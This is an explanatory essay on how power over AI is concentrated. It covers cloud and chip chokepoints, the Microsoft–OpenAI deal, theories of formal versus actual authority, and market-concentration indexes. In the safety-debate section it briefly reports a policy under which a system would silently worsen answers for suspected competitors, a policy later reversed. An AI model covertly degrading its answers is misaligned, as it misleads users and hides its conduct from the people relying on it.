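# Do Formal Autonomy and Governance Rules Reduce the Concentration of Power in AI?

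## What it means to concentrate power over AI

Power over artificial intelligence (AI) is concentrated when a few actors can decide how others develop, supply or use it, and those others cannot easily refuse, replace or overrule them. These actors are mostly firms that train the most capable models or own the chips and data centres the models run on, and states that can license, fund or forbid the work. Proposed remedies are of two kinds. Formal remedies include writing rules, dividing functions among separate institutions, and giving an organisation legal independence. The other kind changes what everyone else needs from the powerful actor, for example by paying for public computing power or helping a second supplier enter the market. Formal remedies are attractive because writing a charter costs far less than building a chip factory. How much do they achieve if everyone else still needs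 the same things from the powerful actor?

In July 2019 OpenAI (2019), the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in it and would become its exclusive cloud provider, meaning the only company to rent it computing power from large data centres. OpenAI remained a separate company, and its board had the legal authority to decide which models to train and when to release them. In practice, every large training run needed machines that belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft (2023) kept the exclusivity when the two extended the deal, and added that it would put OpenAI's models into its own consumer and business products. Microsoft (2025) still described OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models, as exclusive to its cloud service Azure, under a contract running to 2030. The companies ended the exclusivity in April 2026, according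 to VCPost's *OpenAI, Microsoft End Exclusive Partnership After 7 Years* (2026). OpenAI may now offer its models through other clouds, though Azure remains the primary one.

OpenAI's board had formal authority, a right to decide granted by a law, charter or contract. Microsoft had a good deal of actual power, the ability to bring about or block an outcome regardless of the formal rules. Nominal autonomy is independence that exists in law or on paper, whether or not the actor can use it. Dependence, an actor's need for something another controls, underlies all of this. It is greater when the need is strong and the alternatives are few, and it becomes entrenched when switching is slow, costly or impossible.

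Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other, since Microsoft used its rights to OpenAI's technology in Copilot, its AI assistant. The balance of power depended on which company had better alternatives, so OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft is not enough to conclude that Microsoft ran it. Suppliers can also hold formal authority. In January 2025, staff of the FTC, a US competition regulator, reported that the largest cloud companies had gained consultation, control and exclusivity rights by investing in OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Outsiders rarely see the contracts that grant these rights.

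Writers on AI risk often use "concentration of power" to mean something larger than power over AI. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as getting one's way despite resistance. In their extreme case, AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, the group uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. This is power gained *through* AI. Power *over* AI is narrower, and much of it already exists. Stead and Hobbs count unequal access to models and hardware among the routes to their extreme case, but the connection needs an argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe. The argument must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections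 fail.

### Sales, inputs and decisions

People who disagree about whether AI is "concentrated" are often looking at different things. Some look at who sells how much or whose product people use, which is where competition authorities usually start.

Others look at control of inputs, since an input can have tiny sales and still be indispensable. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of gallium, a metal that chips need and almost all of which is refined in China. An input's share of a product's unit cost is θ = px/C, where p is the input's price, x the quantity each unit needs and C the unit cost. A one per cent rise in p raises C by about θ per cent. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost (an invented figure), doubling its price would add a tenth of one per cent to that cost. But without gallium, nobody can make the chip at any price. China has already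 used this leverage, putting gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banning its export to the United States in 2024.

The right to make decisions can also be concentrated among a few people, separately from sales or inputs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to go public, describes a trust that generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. It also describes a single share, which the co-founders hold through a company, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Neither the trust's stock nor that share carries economic rights.

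AI models can compete with one another while power over them is concentrated. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, observes that several competing models may all rely on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. Customers can then choose among several models, but a single company may be able to switch them all off.

### The AI supply chain

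Identifying who could do the switching off requires a map of the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines this chain as a network of organisations linked by relationships that matter for developing or deploying AI. An organisation is upstream of those that rely on its inputs for their AI work, and they are downstream of it. Upstream organisations are therefore nearer the raw materials, and downstream ones are nearer the user.

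Minerals are at the far upstream end, where countries matter more than firms. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but China refines most of it. China leads in both mining and processing rare earths and graphite, with a larger share of processing. Gallium has no ore of its own; producers recover it as a by-product of alumina. In Akimitsu's reading, this concentration comes from the refining capacity countries built, not from geology. That matters for policy because a government can fund a refinery but can't create a mineral deposit.

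Electricity also limits who can build, though no single firm dominates it the way one firm can dominate a chipmaking step. According to Akimitsu, a typical new generator in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid.

NVIDIA and AMD design accelerators, the processors that do AI's heavy computation, and Google designs its own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's most advanced chips and also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Manufacturers need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. These machines are a chokepoint, a supply step with so few providers that one of them can cut off everyone downstream. Software companies depend on these suppliers too. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts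 Doomsday* notes that Anthropic named its reliance on TSMC's factories in Taiwan as a significant vulnerability.

Cloud providers buy the chips, fill data centres with them and rent out the computing power. The largest, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Model developers rent from them or run their own data centres, and buy training data from specialists such as Scale AI and Mercor. The developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French company Mistral, along with Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Those that train the most capable general models are called frontier developers. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The downstream end consists of applications such as ChatGPT and Copilot, the many products that firms build on other companies' models, and the people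 who use them.

"Chain" is a slightly misleading word for all this. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications, so it is upstream of some firms and downstream of others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* describes a loop in which Amazon has invested in Anthropic, Anthropic rents Amazon's data centres, and Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and keeps a fee. Cen and colleagues point out that no firm inside a loop is clearly upstream. Some loops are a sign of a healthy industry, and others may circulate money to inflate valuations. Cen and colleagues' map leaves out private deals and is most detailed around the model companies, because they built it by automated search of public documents, starting with 36 model providers.

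### Four kinds of remedy

Marciniak, who writes about fundamental rights in the European Union, thinks dependence on one of these firms is riskiest when four conditions coincide: the service is important for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the people affected have no effective review. The firm's size is not one of the conditions. The proposed remedies differ in which of these conditions they address.

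Rules on conduct set out what a powerful actor must or must not do. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires certain organisations to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Such rules mostly affect transparency and review, and usually leave the provider as hard to replace as before.

Institutional separation divides functions among legally distinct bodies so that one can check another. For example, a trust may choose directors whom shareholders would otherwise choose, or an outside evaluator may assess a company. Legal independence, a related idea, frees an actor from someone else's orders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests, and that status gives the directors some legal room to make decisions that investors dislike. Legal independence does not protect a company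 from a supplier that declines to renew a contract, because the supplier is not giving orders.

Dependence falls when people need a resource less or have more alternative sources. A government might fund refineries outside China, for example, or computing power for universities. Open-weight models can also reduce dependence. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief, credits open-source development with lowering entry costs and reducing reliance on a few providers, but warns that open standards can also favour early movers.

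Formal rules can't be cleanly separated from dependence, because some rules are meant to reduce it. Suppose a law makes a cloud provider explain in writing why it suspended an account. The customer learns the reason but is as dependent on the provider as before. An equally formal law could make the provider let customers move their data and software to a rival in a usable form. Leaving would then be easier, which would make the threat to leave believable even for customers who stay. The OECD recommends measures of this second type, including interoperability (making different vendors' systems work together) and scrutiny of acquisitions and partnerships that lock users in. It is therefore more useful to ask how a particular rule changes the weaker party's alternatives than whether rules work in general.

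### The main positions

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, sees dependence on those companies as the main issue. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that the industry's faith in ever larger models benefits the firms that already own the computing power, the data and the routes to customers. Such firms also back the apparent challengers: Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. On this view, the important question about OpenAI is not whether ChatGPT is useful but whether the company's unaccountable power, which is tied to Microsoft's, is good for society.

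The OECD's evidence suggests that a few firms have not yet locked up the market for models. Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, and a developer that offers the best quality for the price typically keeps that position for only a few months. But the same brief describes the risks in chips, cloud and data as real, persistent and likely to intensify. The OECD and AI Now mostly describe different layers of the industry, and their main disagreement would be over how much competition among models matters. A business that can switch models every few months has real leverage over model developers, but may have none over the cloud providers that those developers all rent from. Falling prices are also weak evidence of who decides what to build.

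In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers argues against handing authority to affected communities that would run small models on shared infrastructure. Somebody has to fund that infrastructure, enforce common standards and settle disputes over data, and he argues that communities acting by voluntary agreement lack the resources, technical capacity and legal authority to do so. He also rejects a single framework for breaking the labs' power. He prefers many overlapping bodies, such as medical licensing boards, insurers and public purchasers, with governments coordinating on a few problems like the security of frontier models. He concedes that none of this changes who produces those models.

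Chalmers places AI Now among the decentralisers, which seems only half right, because *Artificial Power* welcomes the antitrust rulings against Google, and antitrust is about as state-driven as remedies get. His own checks also rely, more than he acknowledges, on institutions not being dependent on a particular AI system. A hospital's purchasing officer can refuse an unsafe system only if the hospital can buy another or do without one. Otherwise, the officer has only nominal autonomy.

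### Why some concentration has defenders

The simplest defence of concentration is scale. Training a frontier model has enormous fixed costs, and ten firms training separately would each have to pay them. Cen and colleagues note that supply chains form because specialists are more efficient, and Marciniak grants that large firms can mobilise resources and offer reliable, widely available tools. These points support having few producers, but they don't justify letting those producers set whatever terms they like, just as the high cost of water mains doesn't justify letting a water company choose its customers.

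The safety defence of concentration is more contentious. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that competition may push developers into a race to the bottom in which models outpace safeguards, and recommends that they coordinate on safety research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes much further and proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and private firms, with a lead large enough to remove the temptation to cut corners. It acknowledges that this would mean going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) finds the same trade-off. When large organisations are well ahead of what everyone else can run, trusted ones have time to work out safety procedures, but small groups also have time to accumulate power.

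Critics doubt that concentrating power over AI for the sake of safety is a good trade. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought calls the overall effect of merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence very unclear, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, disputes that concentration brings safety. He argues that safety comes from error correction, which requires many people who can challenge those in charge. His example is a mid-2026 Anthropic policy that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing systems, which Anthropic reversed after researchers objected. He wants a public research commons with frontier-scale computing power, but admits that it would not match the budgets of the largest labs.

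Konwinski's example depends on outsiders who noticed and could object, and a single project would need some substitute for them. The allied-project proposal relies on strong scrutiny, such as oversight by Congress and the courts. Those overseers would have formal authority over a project with priority access to most of the advanced chips, and they would have no rival project to turn to.

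## Why formal authority and actual power differ

An overseer can hold every legal right over an AI project and still have less power over it than the people who run it. Sociologists and economists explained how this happens before large AI models existed, in studies of small groups, firms, elections and foreign trade. Their explanations differ in ways that matter for policy. An overseer may give way because they need something the other side has, or because they don't know what the staff are doing, and a remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other.

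### Power as the other side's dependence

Researchers in the 1950s liked to rank the members of a community by how powerful they were. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, thought this made little sense, because a person can dominate one neighbour and defer to another. Power belongs to a relation between two actors, who may be people or groups. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and explained it with one equation:

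Power of A over B = Dependence of B on A

The reverse equation holds as well, since A usually wants something from B. The difference between the two is A's power advantage.

B's dependence on A has two parts: how much B cares about goals that A can help or hinder, and how hard it would be for B to reach them without A. The difficulty of switching to an alternative counts, so a second supplier that would take two years to move to barely reduces dependence. In one of Emerson's examples, a home builder needs a loan. If another lender opens, the first lender loses power over the builder, even if the builder never borrows from the second and nobody's legal rights change.

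Equal dependence does not cancel out. Two firms that cannot do without each other have a great deal of power over each other, so mutual dependence between AI developers and their suppliers constrains both sides even where neither has the upper hand. Unequal dependence tends to be unstable, because A's demands give B a reason to change the relation. Emerson derives exactly four ways to restore balance. Take a developer, the weaker party, that rents computing power from a cloud provider:

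1. The weaker party loses interest in what the stronger one offers. The developer decides that small models are good enough.
2. The weaker party finds other sources. The developer signs with a second provider.
3. The stronger party comes to want more from the weaker one. The provider builds the developer's models into its own products. Emerson's usual case is a group that gives prestige to a valued member who could easily leave. Prestige costs the group little, and the member comes to need it.
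4. The stronger party loses its alternatives. Developers that used to bid against one another bargain as one, as workers do in a union.

B's values may also shift so that A's demands hurt less, which Emerson calls cost reduction. This leaves the balance of power unchanged. For example, a safety team that comes to share management's view of acceptable risk will disagree with management less often but have the same power as before. Outsiders could mistake it for a team that wins its arguments.

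In Emerson's theory, authority is power that a coalition both supports and limits. A university dean can force a lecturer to hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would back the dean, but they would side with the lecturer if the dean ordered the lecturer to polish the dean's car. By the same reasoning, a clause in a company's charter is about as strong as the coalition of judges, shareholders, staff and officials who would act if someone broke it.

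Emerson did not specify how the two determinants of dependence combine, or offer a single way to measure dependence. Nor does his theory predict which of the four rebalancing moves will happen without a look at the particular case. His evidence came from two experiments on group behaviour, a very different setting from a contract for chips. They found, for example, that people conformed less to a group when other groups accepted them. The equation is best treated as a guide to finding out who needs what and where else they could get it.

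### Authority without information

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, consider a boss who can overrule her subordinate whenever she likes. They argue that she often doesn't because she knows too little. They call effective control over decisions "real authority", which is close to what actual power means here.

In their model, a principal hires an agent to investigate at least three projects that look identical beforehand. The principal's favourite is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the agent's aims suit her. Likewise, if her favourite goes ahead, he gets βb on average. The principal learns all the payoffs with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise that probability by working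 harder. Some projects would be very bad, so anyone who doesn't know the payoffs prefers doing nothing to picking at random.

An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because on average she gains from it. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

Principal: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − her cost of learning

Agent: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − his cost of learning

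Suppose the principal is a company's board, which learns the facts with probability 0.2, and the agents are its managers, who learn them with probability 0.9. The board's choice prevails 20 per cent of the time. In another 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases, only the managers know the facts, and the board approves their proposal. In the remaining 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent, neither knows the facts and nothing happens. The managers get their way more than three times as often as the board, although they have no formal authority.

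We can use the same numbers to calculate how much the board's final say is worth. Suppose the board's favourite project is worth 100 to the board, and the managers' favourite is worth 50 to it on average.

| Arrangement | Board's choice prevails | Managers' choice prevails | Nothing happens | Value to the board, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board has the final say and learns the facts 20% of the time | 20% | 72% | 8% | 56 |
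| Managers have the final say; the board learns the facts 20% of the time | 2% | 90% | 8% | 47 |
| Board has the final say and learns the facts 50% of the time | 50% | 45% | 5% | 72.5 |

Transferring the final say changes the outcome only when both sides know the facts, which happens 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time. This board would lose 9 points if it lost the final say, but would gain 16.5 from better information with no change in its legal rights. Information and the final say also make each other more valuable, since the better-informed board would lose 22.5 points if the managers took over the final say.

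The table holds everyone's effort fixed, but Aghion and Tirole are mainly interested in how effort responds. Managers who expect the board to overrule them have less reason to investigate, so closer supervision reduces their initiative. That loss can be smaller than the benefit of a better-informed board. In this example, the managers' chance of knowing the facts would have to fall from 90 per cent to below 24 per cent before the better-informed board did worse than the original one, leaving aside the resources the board uses to learn the facts.

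Subordinates gain real authority in ordinary circumstances. A principal who supervises too many matters learns less about each, and one who must decide quickly investigates less. When several owners share the gains, each may leave the checking to the others. An AI company's directors can easily be in all three situations at once, with a release date approaching and most of their information coming from the people who built the model.

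Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out much of what Emerson cared about. Once the principal is informed, she gets what she wants. In the basic version, nobody needs the option of quitting, because the principal's decisions never leave the agent worse off than if nothing had happened. Aghion and Tirole explain how ignorance can keep people with authority from getting their way, but their model doesn't cover a board that knows exactly what it wants, orders it, and then retreats because the staff threaten to leave.

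### How a powerful group can cancel a legal reform

Both theories treat the legal rules as given. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) ask what happens after those rules change. They separate *de jure* power, which political institutions allocate, from *de facto* power, which groups have through wealth, weapons or organisation. These correspond closely to formal authority and actual power.

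Their model has a small elite of M members and a much larger number of citizens. In each period the two groups compete, and the winner chooses both today's economic rules and tomorrow's political system. Each elite member spends some amount u on informal influence such as lobbying or bribery, and φ measures how much power a unit of spending buys. The citizens' power depends partly on luck, because it is hard to predict when a large group will manage to organise. In a democracy they also get a fixed legal advantage, η. The elite therefore wins a democratic contest when

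φMu ≥ luck + η

Citizens could also spend on influence, but in equilibrium they spend nothing because each has too little to gain from winning, while each member of the small elite has a lot to gain.

Suppose a reform introduces democracy, which gives citizens a political advantage of η, while spending on influence remains as effective as before. Winning is worth as much to the elite as it was, and further influence costs them the same, so they spend more until their chance of winning returns to its earlier level. Each of the M elite members spends η/(φM) more, where φ is the power that a unit of spending buys. With invented numbers, if the reform gives citizens an advantage of 10, there are five elite members, and a unit of spending buys a unit of power, each member spends 2 more, which cancels the advantage. Economic policy then favours the elite exactly as often as it did before democracy.

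A somewhat stronger reform can make things worse, because the more the elite stands to lose under democracy, the more reason its members have to avoid it. Over a range of values in the model, a bigger legal advantage for citizens raises the elite's chance of winning. The model also implies that an elite is more likely to dominate when it has fewer members, more at stake and more patience. This is a concern for AI policy because a concentrated industry has few members, each with a great deal at stake.

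But legal change does matter under several conditions:

- The new rules make informal influence less effective, for example by preventing threats of violence or the capture of political parties. The elite then offsets only part of the reform.
- Something reduces what the elite gains from winning. Competitive markets do this, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson expect political and economic reforms to work better together.
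- The legal advantage is so large that fighting it no longer pays. Democracy can then become permanent, although the older pattern may survive too if everyone expects it to.

The elite exactly offsets the reform only under very specific conditions. If each extra unit of influence takes more resources than the last, the elite offsets only part of the reform.

After the Civil War, the American South had to free and enfranchise enslaved people, but landowners kept control through disenfranchisement, intimidation and limits on workers' movement. More effective reforms took almost another century. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, by contrast, strengthened Parliament and also ended trading monopolies and other privileges, so it changed who had economic as well as legal power.

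The two economists also describe "captured democracy". If overturning a political system is harder than influencing policy within it, the elite may leave the system standing and still get the policies it wants, sometimes more often than under the old regime. The "more often" result depends on their technical assumptions. Similarly, a company's management could keep an oversight committee and concentrate on winning each decision that comes before it.

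The model fits AI imperfectly. Its elite has one shared interest, whereas AI companies compete and some might welcome a rule that hurts a rival. The elite's membership is also fixed. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that in many countries, including Bolivia and Mexico, a new elite replaced the old one and adopted its worst practices, which their model doesn't explain. Breaking up a dominant AI company could likewise let new companies take its place and adopt its worst practices.

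### Asymmetric trade and structural power

Dependence also operates between countries, where no court or parliament stands above both sides. Albert Hirschman's 1945 book, written with Germany's recent trading methods in view, asked under what conditions a state can use commerce as an instrument of power. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up 2 per cent of the neighbour's imports. A break in trade would be a crisis for one and a nuisance for the other, even if a treaty describes them as equals. A large state can seek out this asymmetry by steering its trade towards smaller partners. In Hirschman (1945), *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, two of the statistical chapters measure how far large countries favoured small ones and how heavily weak nations relied on a few markets or suppliers. (The second of these indexes is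 an ancestor of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the standard measure of market concentration.)

Trade can also strengthen a country directly, by letting it stockpile resources and move its purchases to reliable partners. Hirschman called this the supply effect. In an essay on interest.co.nz, Barry Eichengreen sees it in today's efforts to make semiconductors at home and stockpile rare earths. A small country that takes these steps also reduces another country's influence over it.

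Akimitsu connects Hirschman to the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that states can exploit their control over the central points of global networks, both by cutting rivals off and by collecting information from whatever passes through. The collection of information is easy to overlook in AI. A government with legal reach over a large cloud provider might learn a good deal about who is training which models without threatening to cut off service.

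Hirschman's argument applies only if a government can direct its country's trade, and exporters may not want to lose sales for foreign policy. Emerson's theory also suggests that using this leverage may gradually destroy it, because the dependent side has a strong reason to look for other suppliers. How quickly this happens depends on the goods. A buyer can replace an ordinary metal part in weeks, but replacing a chip factory takes years.

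*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) summarizes the political economist Susan Strange's 1988 theory of structural power as concerning the capacity to shape the framework within which others act, rather than influence over a particular decision. Herrera attributes this power to control over finance, infrastructure, supply chains, standards and regulation, and is especially concerned about countries that adopt AI widely without controlling any of these. If most of a country's software runs on one company's tools, that company affects what the country's engineers learn and which projects look feasible, without making threats or giving orders.

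*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) defines structural power more narrowly, as the ability to shape outcomes through one's position in a network. The paper shows that totals can hide this power, since a country that used to trade with two partners and now trades with only one may report the same volume of trade while being far more vulnerable. It also cites research on shareholders who control companies without a majority, through chains of holdings.

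The network version is easier to measure than Strange's broader version. Every standard helps some companies more than others, and it is hard to say in advance which advantages amount to power. Herrera acknowledges that his propositions are conceptual and still need testing. The idea is most useful as a warning that an actor that decides what people can dispute may never need to win a dispute.

### What formal rules can do

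Formal rules still matter, because they can create dependence where none existed. Suppose a law forbids the sale of an AI model without a licence. Developers want to sell, and only the regulator can issue the licence, so by Emerson's definition they now depend on the regulator. A veto works the same way, because everyone else then needs the holder's consent. A right to sue for damages makes it more expensive for a provider to cut off a customer, and gives that customer some recourse.

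Formal rights can also produce information. Aghion and Tirole add a variation in which one of the projects would harm the principal, and she cannot tell which. If she can check the agent's evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows her that his proposal isn't the harmful one, which makes her veto useful even though she knows nothing. This doesn't work when she has only the agent's word, so the ability to verify a developer's safety tests is about as important as the right to see them. Rights to documents, staff and independent experts also raise the principal's own chance of learning the facts.

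Formally granting managers independence also changes how they behave. Managers who know that the board cannot reverse their decision have more reason to find out which decision is best. A promise not to interfere is weaker, because a board that learns of a better option will be tempted to break its promise. A board that expects to deal with many managers over the years may still keep its word to protect its reputation.

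Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that one has to study how groups respond to institutions, not that institutions are unimportant. Even a reform they would call fully offset costs the elite money every year. The conditions that make reform last are also partly legal. Limits on lobbying, protection against intimidation and action against monopolies are rules that change what informal influence can achieve.

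Rules work only if someone is able and willing to enforce them. A licensing regulator has power over a developer only if the state would give up the developer's products, and a government that uses them in its own offices may hesitate. Regulators may also lack jurisdiction. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated steps of the AI supply chain because they are under foreign or state control, which leaves export controls and industrial policy as the available tools. A rule's force can also depend on the market. China's export licences for gallium would be only a minor inconvenience if buyers had other sources.

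### When a formal change should work

The theories lead to different expectations about the same reform, and those expectations can be wrong, which makes them worth writing down.

| Theory | A formal change should alter outcomes when | It should be neutralised when | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson | It gives the weaker side another source, or control over something the stronger side needs | Both sides need each other exactly as much as before | Who gives way in open disputes, before and after |
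| Aghion and Tirole | The body that gains a right has its own information, and its aims differ from those of the people it oversees | It knows only what those people choose to report | Proposals that the body rejects or sends back |
| Acemoglu and Robinson | It is very large, or also makes influence less effective or victory less valuable | A few firms with much at stake can lobby as freely as before | Spending on influence rises while outcomes stay the same |
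| Hirschman | The dependent country can replace the supply quickly | Replacement would take years | Concessions that follow a threat to cut trade |
| Strange, as Herrera applies her | It changes who sets standards or allocates investment | It regulates conduct and leaves both to the same actors | Whether the same actors still set the terms for newcomers |

The reverse prediction may be easier to test. If dependence is what matters, outcomes should change when a second supplier enters a market, even if no law or contract has changed and few customers have switched. If customers' terms stay the same, that is evidence against Emerson's theory, unless the new supplier wasn't a real alternative.

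It is hard to tell who holds actual power when nobody openly disagrees. Power in Emerson's sense is visible only when one side demands something that the other resists. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that people who expect to lose stop making proposals. The most useful cases are therefore open conflicts in which one side got its way.

Enacted rules are also a biased sample of possible rules. Companies fight hardest against the rules that would hurt them most, so those that pass may be the ones they expected to tolerate. A poor record for existing rules would then be weak evidence against stronger ones. The bias can also make rules look more effective than they are. Legislators may dare to pass a strict rule only after a company has lost much of its power, and people will then credit the rule with a change that had already happened.

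Suppose a government gives a regulator a veto over new frontier models, and after two years the regulator has blocked nothing. If the cause is ignorance, the regulator will have relied on the developers' own tests, and better staff and access should lead to some refusals. If the cause is dependence, the regulator will have found problems but backed down when a developer threatened to leave the country, and extra staff will mostly help it document the problems better before it backs down. If companies have offset the law, their lobbying will have grown, and the legislature will probably have narrowed the veto or cut the regulator's budget. Developers may also be submitting safer models because they expect a refusal otherwise, in which case the veto is working well even though the public record shows no refusals.

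## Measuring market shares from chips to models

Dependence is hard to measure directly, because it turns on alternatives that the weaker party may never have tried. Market shares are easier to find, so most attempts to measure concentration start there. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) turns a list of shares into one number. With each firm's share s in per cent,

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, equivalent to about five and a half equal firms. From 2010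 to 2023, the threshold was 2,500.

In early 2026 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 28, 21 and 14 per cent of the global cloud market. Their squares add up to

28² + 21² + 14² = 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421

Other providers hold the remaining 37 per cent. If they are all tiny, they add almost nothing to the index. None is bigger than Google, so they would add the most if two had 14 per cent each and a third had 9, which would add 473 points and bring the index to 1,894. The three largest shares therefore aren't quite enough to show whether the cloud market is above or below the threshold. It is probably below, since the index can't exceed about 1,570 if no other provider has more than 4 per cent.

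Agencies use the index mainly to judge mergers. A merger of firms with shares a and b raises it by 2ab, so combining Microsoft's and Google's clouds, which nobody has proposed, would add 2 × 21 × 14 = 588 points and push even the lowest estimate past 1,800. The index is much less informative about markets where the set of firms isn't changing, as in most of the AI supply chain.

### From models back to minerals

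Akimitsu applies the formula to each step of the chain, using shares from government mineral statistics and market-research firms as of July 2026. Where a source groups small producers together, Akimitsu omits their squared shares, so the index values are lower bounds. The last column of this table is 10,000 divided by the index.

| Step | Who is counted | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent |
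|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Firms | 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Firms | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Firms | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Firms | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | Firms | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Cobalt refining | Countries | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
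| Graphite processing | Countries | 93% (China) | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Copper mining | Countries | 23% (Chile) | 1,206 | 8.3 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, while public debate about competition focuses on models, the least concentrated layer. These concentration scores support the argument that antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated layers. An agency can block a cloud company from buying a model developer, but it can't create a second lithography company.

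The difference in concentration between cloud services and chipmaking is too large for data errors to explain. But concentration changes less steadily along the supply chain than Akimitsu suggests. Lithography, in the middle of the chain, is more concentrated than any mineral, and copper mining is less concentrated than the cloud. Minerals also vary a lot by stage. Graphite has an index of 1,833 for reserves, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing.

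The claim about antitrust has a large exception. According to Akimitsu, one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators. That firm is Nvidia, an American company well within reach of American law. Akimitsu gives no concentration index for accelerators because the smaller suppliers' shares are missing, but 86² alone is 7,396, which would put accelerators close to advanced packaging. ASML is Dutch and therefore subject to EU competition law. American and EU authorities can investigate how these companies treat customers and rivals, even if they cannot quickly create another supplier.

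### Firms or countries

The table switches from firms to countries at minerals, which accounts for some of the rise. The three largest cloud providers are all American, so the United States has at least 63 per cent of the cloud market. A country-level index would therefore be at least 63² = 3,969, nearly three times the firm-level figure.

The index changes even more for models when the count is by country instead of by developer. Akimitsu gets an index of about 490 for frontier models released in 2025 when counting by developer. Chinese organisations released 79 of those 164 models and American ones 68, so the index by country is about 4,040. Akimitsu's country figure for 2026 is higher, at 5,539, but it covers only 23 models released through July and could easily fall by the end of the year.

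Whether to measure market shares by country or by company depends on who can make the decision that worries people. For export bans, the country is the sensible unit because a government can restrict all its producers at once, as China's already has with gallium. For prices, the company is usually the better unit, since companies from the same country, such as Amazon and Google, set their cloud prices separately. The country figures in the table are therefore good evidence about the risk of a supply cut-off but weak evidence about everyday market power.

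### Who owns the computing power

Cloud market shares measure sales of all cloud services, including ordinary storage and databases, so chip ownership is more relevant to AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, published an estimate on 14 April 2026 that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

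Some reports give the share as about two-thirds, a figure that also comes from Epoch AI, in its newsletter. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the researchers corrected their data on 15 April because they had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners, which inflated the world total by around 5 per cent. Removing that excess raises two-thirds to about 70 per cent, so the correction probably explains most of the gap with the 71 per cent figure, which is the one to use.

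One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI adds up every chip's peak speed on a common kind of arithmetic and divides by the H100's peak speed. This is a reasonable way to combine different chips, but a chip's real speed depends on the work it is doing. The total counts delivered chips, including some that were not yet installed.

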